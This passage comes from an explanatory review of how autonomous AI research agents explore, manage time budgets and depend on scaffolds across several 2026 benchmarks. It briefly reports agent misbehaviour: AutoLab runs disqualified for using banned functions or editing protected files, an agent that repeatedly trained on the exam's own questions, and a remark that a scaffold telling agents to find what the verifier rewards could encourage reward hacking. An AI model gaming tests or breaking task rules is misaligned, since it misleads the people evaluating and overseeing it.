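Much of the difference is probably due to how many steps each agent completed. Every agent was allowed 100 steps, but only The AI Scientist used them all. AIDE completed 54% with GPT-5 and 69% with Gemini, partly because the cloud service it ran on sometimes failed. Claude Code often decided to stop early and completed 7%. An agent that takes seven steps can't explore much and is unlikely to improve much, so diversity and performance would rise together even if diversity had no effect on performance.

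AIDE could also edit only one file at a time, and it sometimes wrote new components that the rest of the program never used. It failed to beat the baseline on two tasks. Claude Code ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, so its low scores can't be attributed to its search method.

The first version's scoring also favoured broad search, because taking the best test result from any step in any of three runs rewards many varied attempts. The 2026 version chooses by validation score and averages the runs, which makes it better evidence. However, the tasks and models changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate what reversed the result.

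### Ten weeks on one problem

A hundred steps is short compared with a real research programme. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that tested roughly a hundred ideas over about ten weeks, using some 2,400 GPU-hours. Its task was to design an image classifier that compares the network's internal channels with one another, rather than comparing positions in the image as the usual design does. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if it beat the current best version and otherwise undid it.

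Safdar and Saadeldin measured plateaus by the share of ideas that succeeded, both in each period and over the last ten ideas. Four of the first six ideas succeeded, with an average gain of 5.71 percentage points in accuracy. Five of the next seven succeeded but gained only 0.32 points each. In the plateau that followed, six of 29 ideas succeeded, gaining 0.17 points each. The first change, adding a standard component that the starting design lacked, produced about 80% of the improvement on that dataset.

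A low success rate doesn't show whether there were no good changes left or the agent had stopped finding them. The agent may also have accepted some changes that scored higher by luck and rejected some that worked, because a gain of 0.17 percentage points is only about 17 more correct images in 10,000.

The plateau ended when the researchers gave the agent access to scientific literature, permitted more changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of ideas that changed the code rather than just the settings rose from 5% to 76%. The success rate recovered to 38%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear whether the literature was the important one.

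The evidence on anchoring, the habit of staying near a recent success, comes from the agent's log. In the second and third phases, every idea extended the current best version. Near the end, the agent found a useful way to simplify the channel comparison. Its next five ideas were all variations on that simplification, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another variation. Its sixth idea was different, but it also failed.

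Safdar and Saadeldin also report that after a bold idea failed, the agent became cautious and proposed only small changes for several turns. They don't say how many bold ideas there were or give a rule for identifying them, so this is an impression from one run. Becoming cautious after an expensive failure may also be sensible.

They attribute most of the anchoring to their own rule. An agent that must undo every change that doesn't help, and has only one working copy, does greedy search regardless of the model's own tendencies. Their view that caution and a preference for familiar papers come from the model itself is more speculative, since they tried no other rule or model.

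One of their results shows that a greedy rule can discard a change that would help later. Removing Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, improved the small network's result by 0.68 points on a dataset with ten classes, but adding it back improved a larger network's result by 0.77 points on a dataset with 100 classes. The agent retried Mixup only after the researchers had changed the scale of the problem and told the agent to tune the training again. A record of the conditions under which each change failed would have made it easier to know what to retry.

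### Planning what to explore

*TrainExplorer* (2026), from researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, describes an agent that lists its options before it starts. The researchers had noticed that agents tend to choose one familiar training method and then adjust only its details. They tested their agent on PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a small model for an exam.

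TrainExplorer starts with a library of more than 300 papers on training. A planning agent picks suitable methods from it, such as several ways to select data and to train, and judges whether each would fit the time available. A second agent then chooses an earlier version and proposes a change to one part of it, a third carries out the change, and a fourth compares the result with the earlier version. Since only one part differs, the agents can tell more easily what made the result better or worse.

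With GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench's weighted scale, compared with 31.7 for Claude Code using the same model. It also beat OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.2. TrainExplorer changed its training method or data source from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

To find out which part of the design helped, the researchers removed the planning and the one-change-at-a-time rule in turn:

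| Version | Score with Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| Full TrainExplorer | 37.8 |
| Several parts may change at once | 34.2 |
| No strategy planning | 32.5 |

Both parts seem useful. On this base model, the best competing agent built for such training scored about 35.0, so TrainExplorer would have lost its lead if either part were removed. But the test covers only one of the four base models, and the researchers don't report how much the scores would vary across repeated ten-hour runs.

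Removing the planning also removes what the agent learned from the library, so the loss of 5.3 points may come more from missing knowledge of good training methods than from missing foresight. Testing an agent that received the same papers but no plan would separate the two effects. The higher switching rate doesn't resolve this, because an agent can change its method often without choosing well, and the ablation results don't include how often each reduced version switched.

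### When exploration should pay

Whether to explore depends on what else the agent could do with the same experiments. As a rough rule, a new approach is worth trying if

p × G > k × g

where p is the chance that it works, G is the gain if it does, k is the number of experiments needed to give it a fair trial, and g is the average gain from one more experiment on the current approach. Suppose a new design has a 20% chance of adding 5 points and needs ten experiments. Its expected gain is 1 point. Early in a run, when each small change still adds 0.3 points, the same ten experiments would add 3 points, so the agent should carry on. On a plateau where each adds 0.05, they would add only half a point, and the new design is the better choice. With four experiments left, it probably isn't, because the agent can't finish the trial.

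This is harder when experiments are resource-intensive, since an agent that can run only five training jobs may not be able to give even one new approach a fair trial. Thinking or reading before each job is then more valuable, which may partly explain TrainExplorer's good results.

Noise can also make greedy search reject real improvements. For example, an agent might keep a program whose true accuracy is 80% because a lucky measurement put it at 80.5%. A change that truly adds 0.2 points must then score above 80.5% to be accepted. If measurements have a standard deviation of half a point, this happens only about 27% of the time. Lucky measurements can mislead wider search too. Repeating measurements helps in both cases but uses up experiments.

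None of these studies varies the resources an experiment uses, the noise or the budget while keeping everything else the same. FML-bench comes closest to testing the rule, since its dense and sparse tasks differ roughly in g. But it gives every agent 100 steps and counts a quick test the same as one that takes 40 minutes.

Its results hint at how the budget affects the comparison. The AI Scientist v2 made 30% of its gains in the second half of its runs, and Autoresearch made 19%. With only 50 steps, Autoresearch's greedy search would probably have done better, although The AI Scientist v2 divides its stages according to the budget and would have moved through them faster. A longer run might favour The AI Scientist v2's tree search, but Autoresearch found its best version at step 91 on average, so it was often still improving when the budget ran out.

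## Do agents make good use of their time and compute?

Unlike FML-bench, most of these benchmarks set a limit in hours, so the agent has to manage a clock as well as a search.

### What managing a budget involves

Before an agent starts a long training job, it needs to know roughly how long the job will take. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't check before starting a 15-hour job in PostTrainBench, although timing the first 100 steps would have taken less than four minutes.

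The agent also has to reserve time to save its trained model in the right place and check that it runs, since the model is useless otherwise. If that takes half an hour of a ten-hour run, the last training job has to end by nine and a half hours.

Working in parallel saves time when two jobs need different resources. While the graphics processor trains one model, the agent can prepare data for the next. Running two training jobs on the same graphics processor usually saves less time, because they share its memory and computing power. Background jobs also cause mistakes. Rank and colleagues instructed Claude Code to wait for every process to finish before sending its last message, because it could wrongly assume that background jobs would finish after it stopped.

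Finally, the agent must decide when to stop. Another hour is worthwhile if the expected improvement is worth more than the hour costs. Where only the final result counts, the agent gets no credit for finishing early, so if it keeps a copy of its best version, it has little reason to stop. Stopping early may well make sense for a paying user, though. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so a full ten-hour run costs up to $30, not counting the charges for the agent's own model.

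### Why a quarter of AutoLab's runs scored zero

Xu and colleagues sorted AutoLab's 302 zero-score runs into four groups by cause.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout or full context | The agent never made a final submission |
| Capability gap | The agent submitted something wrong, incomplete or no better than the baseline |
| Rule violation | The agent used a banned function or changed a protected file, for example |
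| Other | A server or the test environment failed |

Some agents misused their time, in two opposite ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Tencent's Hunyuan 3 often worked until the time limit without submitting. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little work, with most of their time left.

Some attempts timed out because the model thought for too long before acting. Single replies could take more than 1,500 seconds, and five of those would use up a two-hour budget. In nine of its 12 attempts at the CUDA tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, and it scored zero on all four tasks. The much smaller V4-Flash averaged 0.24 on the same tasks, so the larger model was probably capable of scoring some points. Only models with downloadable weights had this problem. Their speed depends partly on the company that runs them, and a slow server would make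 the problem worse.

Agents probably stop early more often than the zero scores suggest. An agent that stops after one good edit still gets points, as Grok did on the attention task, so its run isn't among the 302. Xu and colleagues count agents that give up before making any improvement under "capability gap", which therefore mixes agents that couldn't solve the task with agents that hardly tried.

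### Ten hours to train a small model

PostTrainBench makes time management harder because a single training job can take hours. The agent starts with one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma 3 4B) and one of seven exams, but no code or data. A full evaluation covers all 28 combinations. The agent can run a script at any point to check how much time remains.

Rank and colleagues combine the seven exams into a weighted average. Each exam's weight is proportional to

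1 ÷ (score of the developers' own post-trained models − score of the untrained models)

An exam on which the developers gained little therefore gets a large weight, and closing the whole gap on any exam adds about 6.2 points to the average. The untrained models average 7.5 and the developers' versions 51.1. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.6 and GPT-5.2 at 21.4. The last column of the table, calculated from the published weights, shows where Opus gained its points.

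| Exam | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 1.3 |
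| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.6 |

More than half of the gain came from the first two exams. On GPQA, random guessing gives 25%, so a model that had learned only to answer in the required format would score about as well as the one Opus trained. Rank and colleagues agree that much of the early progress consists of teaching the format, and expect scores up to about 30 to be relatively easy to reach. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises the untrained models' score to 18.1, and only five of the 22 agents they list scored higher.

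Agents beat the developers' own versions of the models in a few places. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a function-calling exam, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's. Codex Max repeatedly trained on questions from this exam, so the 89% is reliable only if the judge didn't miss a violation. Google and Hugging Face were also training assistants for general use, usually with far more computing power, whereas the agents were training for a single exam. In a third case, the agent's lead on GPQA was 33% to 31%, which could easily be chance with 448 questions.

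Scores have risen since then, but TrainExplorer's 39.0 is still well below the developers' 51.1. GPT-6 Astra may be considerably better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) included two PostTrainBench tasks, and the models Astra trained averaged 75.9% on them. But that average covers only four graded runs on the programming and school mathematics exams, and some of those runs had far more than ten hours, so it can't be converted into an overall score.

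### How agents spent the ten hours

Most agents stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting it took 1 hour and 39 minutes, and its score rose from 13.8 to 17.8. Claude Opus 4.5 used more of its time and checked the timer regularly.

More reasoning didn't always improve scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at medium reasoning effort and 17.2 at high, even though it worked almost an hour and a half longer at high. Rank and colleagues think the longer reasoning filled the model's context more often, so the scaffold had to summarise earlier work and details got lost.

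They also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at limits above roughly five hours, while Codex Max kept improving up to ten. This is slightly odd, because Codex Max's runs at the medium setting averaged only about four hours. A higher limit may have let a few long runs finish, or it may have led the agent to choose larger experiments from the start, but the average scores don't show which. When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour, and the researchers abandoned the test.

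Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could improve results, but better agents may just find more worth doing, as with the number of steps in AutoLab. The choice of method probably matters too. Nearly every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and spent the rest of its time improving the data and settings. An agent that considers only quick fine-tuning may reasonably conclude after two hours that it has finished. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from whether they are correct. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks but averaged only 16.4 overall. Rank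 and colleagues think agents will probably need such methods, or training on a stronger model's answers, to approach the developers' results.

Rank and colleagues label a result "reprompted" on their leaderboard if the agent stopped early and then received a prompt to continue. The label matters because the test is meant to let agents decide when to stop, and these agents had help with that decision.

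### Can agents work for as long as they are told?

PostTrainBench sets a maximum time, so an agent that stops after an hour hasn't disobeyed its instructions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead told agents to work for a specific time, such as a full 20 minutes, and measured how long they worked. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, office work, programming and a few research tasks, and removed the benchmarks' own time limits. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch, with a different requested time for each attempt. Each request was usually four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's workspace recorded each run, which could last up to twice the longest request for that task.

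A run that lasts half as long as requested and a run that lasts twice as long are both off by a factor of two. The typical error is the geometric mean of these factors:

typical error = exp(average of |ln(actual time ÷ requested time)|)

If one run is off by a factor of 2 and another by a factor of 8, the typical error is a factor of 4. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and the two OpenAI models ran in Codex.

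| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Stopped too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ran too long | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in time when the request rose 16-fold | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It exceeded the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It responded more to the requested time on open-ended work such as PostTrainBench and ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests with no perfect solution, where it worked about 8.5 times as long when the requested time was 16 times as long. It still stopped far too soon on these tasks. On one contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10,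 40 and 150.

Astra kept to time well but didn't always use the time productively. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 of its punctual runs on tasks that required actions. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Fable was still doing real work at the end of all four of its punctual runs, but four runs are too few for a comparison.

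More time usually didn't change Astra's score. Its longest runs lasted about 12 times as long as its shortest, yet its score was the same on 64% of tasks, higher on 23% and lower on about 13%. If chance caused the losses, it probably caused a similar number of gains, so the extra time may have helped on only about one task in ten. This is limited evidence about research engineering, because only 31 of the 222 tasks come from the five benchmarks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko treat as open-ended, and 20 minutes may be no better than one on a multiple-choice question.

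Agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take. In a separate experiment where they weren't asked to work for a set time, Fable's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, Astra's by 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8. Astra can therefore keep to a time it is given without knowing how long a task needs. Most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake in PostTrainBench, but about one training job rather than a whole task. An agent could overestimate its own working time and still underestimate how long a computer will take.

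An agent also has to finish with work that can be scored. Six of the 13 graded PostTrainBench runs in this study, none of them Astra's, left no trained model, either because the agent never saved one or because it was lost when the run ended.

### Weak planning, a missing clock or a habit of finishing early?

A language model has no internal clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken them. When Sol could see its full session, its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. The agents had apparently been reading the time from their logs. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those questions, the three models were off by factors between 1.4 and 2.0, so what remains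 in the logs still helps them somewhat.

Access to a clock isn't enough. Every agent in the duration experiment could check the time, and PostTrainBench supplies a timer script. Part of the difficulty is that a model can check the time only between stretches of reasoning. In one run, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then began to count. It answered after 15 minutes. DeepSeek's long replies in AutoLab could have the same cause. A scaffold might help by cutting off long replies or stating the remaining time before each one.

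The scaffold explains only a small part of the difference between Fable and Astra. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the models' scaffolds on 34 tasks. When the request rose 16-fold, Fable worked about 1.2 times as long in Claude Code and 1.9 times as long in Codex, while Astra worked about 9 times as long in Claude Code and 13 times as long in Codex. The swapped runs went through a different provider, which may have slowed them slightly, but any such effect is much smaller than the gap between the models.

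Training is a plausible explanation for most of this gap. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may learn to control their time when reinforcement learning includes instructions about duration. It also seems plausible that models learn to stop once a result looks right if training gives no reward for work beyond a correct result. People usually want an assistant to stop then, and doing so is harmful only when more work could improve the result. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check this explanation from the finished models. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for reaching an acceptable result quickly and the other for the best result within the limit. If the habit comes from training, only the first copy should stop early on new open-ended tasks.

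Reprompting is a test that takes fewer resources. Researchers can let an agent stop, save its work, and then tell it to continue for the remaining hours. If the score rises substantially, the agent stopped while it could still do useful work, but if it barely rises, either stopping was reasonable or the agent had run out of ideas. Researchers need to compare the reprompted agent with one that spends the same hours on a fresh attempt, because more attempts alone tend to raise the best score.

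To test whether agents lose track of time, researchers could state the remaining time after every command in a randomly chosen half of the runs and leave agents to ask for it in the other half. Fewer timeouts in the runs with automatic updates would show that some agents do. The benefit of these updates may be limited. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite TicToc, a test in which agents kept misjudging whether their information was out of date even when they had timestamps.

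Weak planning should show up in how an agent uses its time when it knows how much is left. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same PostTrainBench task with limits of two, five and ten hours, displaying the time throughout, and having the agent write down how long each job will take before starting it. An agent that plans would start with a smaller job under the two-hour limit and check its estimate against the first few minutes of training. One that starts the same 15-hour job under all three limits has failed to plan. Its written estimate would show whether it underestimated the job, for example at two hours, or correctly estimated 15 hours and started it anyway.

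## How much of the result is due to the scaffold?

A scaffold can do more to help an agent than tell it how much time it has left, and some of this other help can look like the model's own planning.

### What a scaffold can supply

Many scaffolds include a task list. Claude Code, for example, has commands for adding and updating tasks. In the 756 AutoLab runs that Li and colleagues studied, agents added 2,711 tasks and made 4,632 updates, or about four new tasks and six updates per run. The model writes the tasks, but the scaffold provides and stores the list. Scaffolds also summarise earlier work when the history grows too long for the model, so an agent may avoid repeating a failed experiment only because it appears in a summary.

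A scaffold can also save versions of the work and restore the best one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest average final score in that study, 0.502, but the best versions it produced during its runs averaged 0.623. A scaffold that always submitted the best version would have moved the model from last place to fifth of seven. But the scaffold would have to identify that version from local tests, whose results don't always match the hidden verifier's.

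*EdgeBench* uses a stop hook, a small program that runs when an agent tries to finish, to keep agents from ending their runs early. The software also resumes runs after crashes or failures of the model's service. ByteDance's researchers needed these measures to study 12 hours of work, but the measures make it hard to tell how long each model would have continued on its own.

Finally, the scaffold can control when the agent changes its approach. The search methods in FML-bench do this by choosing which version to work on next, and other scaffolds prompt the model at set intervals to check whether it is still making progress.

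### Large effects in AutoLab

Xu and colleagues ran four models in three scaffolds on 25 AutoLab tasks (the 15 on ordinary software and the ten puzzles). They used Terminus-2 for their main results, and Pi-mono is a lightweight alternative. The third scaffold, mini-swe-agent, comes from work on repairing existing code. Models using it tended to submit too early, so they gave it a new prompt.

The prompt describes a greedy search in which the agent measures the baseline, makes a change, tests it, and undoes it if the result gets worse. The agent must not submit its first working version, and should continue until it has used a meaningful part of its budget or matched the reference solution.

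| Model | Pi-mono | Terminus-2 | mini-swe-agent with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.21–0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

(Some of these values come from combining published averages and differences, so they may be off by 0.01.)

Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in one scaffold and 0.64 in another, a difference slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 11 flagship models in the main results. GPT-5.4 came first in Pi-mono, third in Terminus-2 and last in mini-swe-agent. In Pi-mono, it did as well as Kimi did in Terminus-2, so GPT-5.4's low rank in the main results is partly due to the choice of scaffold.

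With this many runs, chance would typically shift an average by about 0.025. GPT-5.4's small loss in mini-swe-agent may therefore be due to chance, but the other models' gains are far too large for that. Xu and colleagues think weaker models gain most from a scaffold that encourages repeated trial, because they can find by testing what a stronger model would work out in one pass. This explanation fits GPT-5.4, which did best in the lightweight scaffold, but it fits Kimi less well, because Kimi was the strongest of the four in Terminus-2 and still gained about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

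The scaffolds also led agents to do different amounts of work. An attempt with Kimi cost $0.40 in Pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-swe-agent, so part of its improvement came from spending five times as much. Persistent agents can still be cheap to run. In mini-swe-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about seven cents per attempt and scored 0.54, higher than GPT-5.4 scored in any of the three scaffolds.

### Small effects in a later study

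Li and colleagues found much smaller differences between scaffolds when they ran three newer models on all 36 AutoLab tasks. They compared Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source scaffold that works with any model), and the scaffold made by each model's developer.

| Model | Claude Code | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | (Claude Code) | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
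| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.587 | 0.642 | 0.633 |

The ranking was the same in every scaffold, and no model's average moved by more than 0.055. GPT-5.5's gains are small enough to be due to chance, but Kimi's are probably real.

Best-of-three scores changed even less, by at most 0.035, and Li and colleagues conclude that scaffolds mainly affect how reliably a model performs. With Opus, however, OpenCode left the average almost unchanged but raised the best-of-three score from 0.790 to 0.825, so Opus's runs became less consistent.

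The overall averages also hide larger changes on particular kinds of task, which partly cancel out. OpenAI's Codex scaffold raised GPT-5.5's average on ordinary software from 0.584 to 0.650 but lowered it on the CUDA tasks from 0.493 to 0.394. There are only four CUDA tasks, so some of that drop may be due to chance. Kimi's own scaffold raised Kimi's average on ordinary software by 0.110. The ranking also depends on which tasks the average covers. On the 25 tasks that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 in Codex averages about 0.76, and Opus in Claude Code about 0.75.

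### Why the two studies differ

The choice of tasks explains little of the difference between the studies. On the same 25 tasks, Kimi-K2.7-Code's average ranged only from 0.62 to 0.70 across scaffolds, while Kimi K2.6's ranged from 0.21 to 0.64.

One likely reason is that the studies tested different scaffolds. Li and colleagues compared full-featured coding tools, which return error messages to the model, condense long histories and offer some kind of task list. Xu and colleagues included a lightweight scaffold and one they modified.

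The instructions may matter more than the scaffold. If Li and colleagues instructed the agent to use its whole time budget in all 36 tasks, as they do in their printed example, the agent was already encouraged to persist under every scaffold, which left less for the scaffold to add. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, only mini-swe-agent received the new prompt, so the scaffold and the instructions changed together.

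Newer models may also need less help from a scaffold, perhaps because their developers trained them on more long tasks. Their higher scores leave less room for improvement.

Researchers could separate the effects of scaffold and prompt by running Kimi K2.6 in Pi-mono with the new prompt and in mini-swe-agent without it. If the prompt explains most of the difference, Pi-mono's score should rise close to 0.64 and mini-swe-agent's should fall sharply. At the prices above, model fees would probably total a few hundred dollars.

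### Letting a model improve the scaffold

A scaffold is a program, so an agent can try to improve it. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to improve the Claude Code scaffold, with LongCat-2.0 as the model running in it. Opus studied that agent's behaviour on three randomly chosen software tasks and revised the scaffold over four rounds. It changed only the opening instructions, a few standing rules and some hooks.

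The new scaffold has three main rules. The agent should find out what the verifier actually rewards, try one larger structural change when its score stops rising, and protect its best tested version from late edits that make it worse. Li and colleagues then froze the scaffold and tested it more widely.

| Where they tested the new scaffold | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used to develop it, with LongCat-2.0 | +0.12 |
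| The other ordinary software tasks, with LongCat-2.0 | +0.06 |
| Ordinary software tasks, with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other kinds of task | No clear gain |

The gains shrink as the tasks and the model differ more from those used in development. The scaffold was tuned to the first three tasks, so the gain there is weak evidence of how it would do on others. If scores vary as much as they did in Xu and colleagues' runs, differences of about 0.035 would commonly arise by chance on the other 12 software tasks. The gain of 0.06 is therefore suggestive, and the 0.03 for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

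It is also unclear which rule helped. Protecting the best version could hardly have helped LongCat, because in the main study its best versions averaged 0.575 and its final versions averaged 0.572. The rule would help DeepSeek-V4-Pro more, since it often lost good work. The scaffold could also encourage reward hacking, because it advises the agent to find out what the verifier rewards.

The scaffold applies the rule about larger changes through a hook. After every five new saved versions, the hook prompts the agent to consider whether progress has stalled and, if so, to try a bigger change. In a run on the agent_tool_routing task, the agent had been refining a Python program. After one of these prompts, it switched to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

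The model chose C, but the scaffold determined when the model was prompted. Someone reading only the code changes wouldn't see the prompt and might credit the model with a well-timed change of plan. The run doesn't show that the prompt caused the switch, because the agent might have tried C anyway. Researchers could test this by continuing the run several times from the version just before the prompt and including the prompt in only half of the continuations.

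Kirgis and colleagues also had a model try to improve the scaffold for their shadow evaluations, with limited success. Part of the reason may be that open research gives the model less to learn from. In AutoLab, a revised scaffold gets a score within hours. A shadow evaluation can take six days and ends with human experts judging the work, so a model can't easily test whether a new rule made the research better.

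### How much text the model can see

Readers of a benchmark can easily overlook the context limit. On 42 tasks from *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's researchers compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, one with a context of 200,000 tokens and the other with 1,000,000. Both could keep notes and files outside the context.

The version with the longer context led by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours and by 4.4 points after 12 hours. If the longer context helped mainly by preserving the history of a long run, this lead should have grown during the run. It may instead help mostly with reading large amounts of material at once, since some EdgeBench tasks involve more than 100,000 lines of code. But the comparison covers only one model, and checking this explanation would require results for individual kinds of task.

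The effect of context length is large enough that it could change EdgeBench's ranking. In the main results, Opus mostly had the longer context, while GPT-5.5 ran in Codex with a limit of 256,000 tokens. Opus finished only 2.9 points ahead, so with 200,000 tokens it might have finished behind GPT-5.5. However, the context experiment used a smaller set of tasks, and the effect may be different on the full set.

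### A team of agents with shared files

The strongest evidence that record-keeping matters comes from AiScientist (a different system from The AI Scientist), which Chen, Chen and colleagues describe in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026). One agent coordinates the work and calls on specialist agents to read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code and run the experiments. The coordinator receives only short summaries and an index of the files. The details stay in shared files, which include the current plan, a log of code decisions and a log of experiments and their failures. Agents can add to the logs but not rewrite them, so a specialist can see what happened before it was called.

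The system's developers tested it on PaperBench's 20 papers, giving each agent 24 hours and one GPU per paper. Scores are percentages of the grading rubric. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are PaperBench's own scaffolds, and IterativeAgent makes the model take more steps.

| Scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-5 | Cost per paper with GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 19.3 | 22.6 | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | 20.6 | 22.4 | $54.90 |
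| AiScientist | 30.5 | 33.7 | $12.20 |

AiScientist beat both standard scaffolds on every paper with both models. With these two models, the choice of scaffold affected scores more than the choice of model. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5 raised AiScientist's score by about 3 points, while replacing the better standard scaffold with AiScientist raised GLM-5's score by about 11.

With GLM-5, IterativeAgent cost 11 times as much as BasicAgent and scored no better, but in AutoLab, weaker models improved when instructed to continue. An agent that is speeding up a program gets frequent measurements. In PaperBench, the agent first has to build a working experiment, and a wrong result may come from a misread paper, faulty data or a bug in the code. Extra steps probably help less when the agent can't tell what went wrong.

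The developers then removed the shared files from the GLM-5 version. Its PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points to 27.3, which was still 4.7 points above the simpler baseline. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning contests, the number in which it would have won a medal fell from 18 (81.8%) to 11 (50.0%). It still produced valid submissions, but far fewer earned silver or gold. Chen and colleagues conclude that the files help less with getting a first version to work than with improving it later.

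This is good evidence that lasting records help, but it doesn't show that planning does. The shared files hold both the plan and the experiment log, so the 6.4-point loss could come from forgetting what to do next or what had already failed. The developers also didn't report results for a single agent using the same files, so the separate specialists may be unnecessary. Grading all 20 PaperBench papers costs about $832, which made repeated evaluations hard to afford, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

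On MLE-bench Lite, AiScientist started more slowly than AIDE and Codex but kept improving after they had levelled off, as one would expect from an agent that invests in preparation. The system's designers made the decision to plan by including specialists that read the task and rank the work before any code exists, and the model fills in the plan.

### What to hold fixed

To support a claim about a model, researchers should give every model in the comparison the same scaffold, instructions, tools, context limit, time and spending limits, and rules for stopping and resuming. A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as Pi-mono suited GPT-5.4, so they should repeat the comparison with the same instructions in at least one very different scaffold. If the ranking changes, the results describe pairs of models and scaffolds and don't justify a single ranking of the models.

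When a claim is about a complete system, its designers can choose the model, the prompts and every other part of it. The tasks, verifier, hardware, internet access, amount of human help and total budget should be the same for all systems, and the budget should include whatever any helper agents use. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 4.3 points higher on PaperBench than Codex with GPT-5.5. Both the model and the scaffold differ between these systems, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore treat Codex as a point of reference and base their claims about AiScientist's design on comparisons that keep the model the same.

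Some scaffolds can prevent an agent from stopping, restore the best version of its work or tell it to reconsider. Researchers making claims about a model's persistence or judgement should also switch these features off or record each time they activate. For EdgeBench, counting how often the stop hook kept each agent from finishing would show which models continued for 12 hours by themselves.

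## What happens when there is no score to improve?

An agent trying to speed up a program can test an idea in seconds and keep whatever makes the program faster. For many research questions, though, the researcher first has to decide what would count as a good answer. Two tests from 2026 come closer to that situation. ResearchGym keeps a published paper's score but withholds its method, while the shadow evaluations give the agent a research question and no score.

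### A known score and a missing method

To build ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025, used a language model to narrow them to 90, and chose five by hand. To check that each paper's code still worked, they restored the withheld method and got scores close to the published ones.

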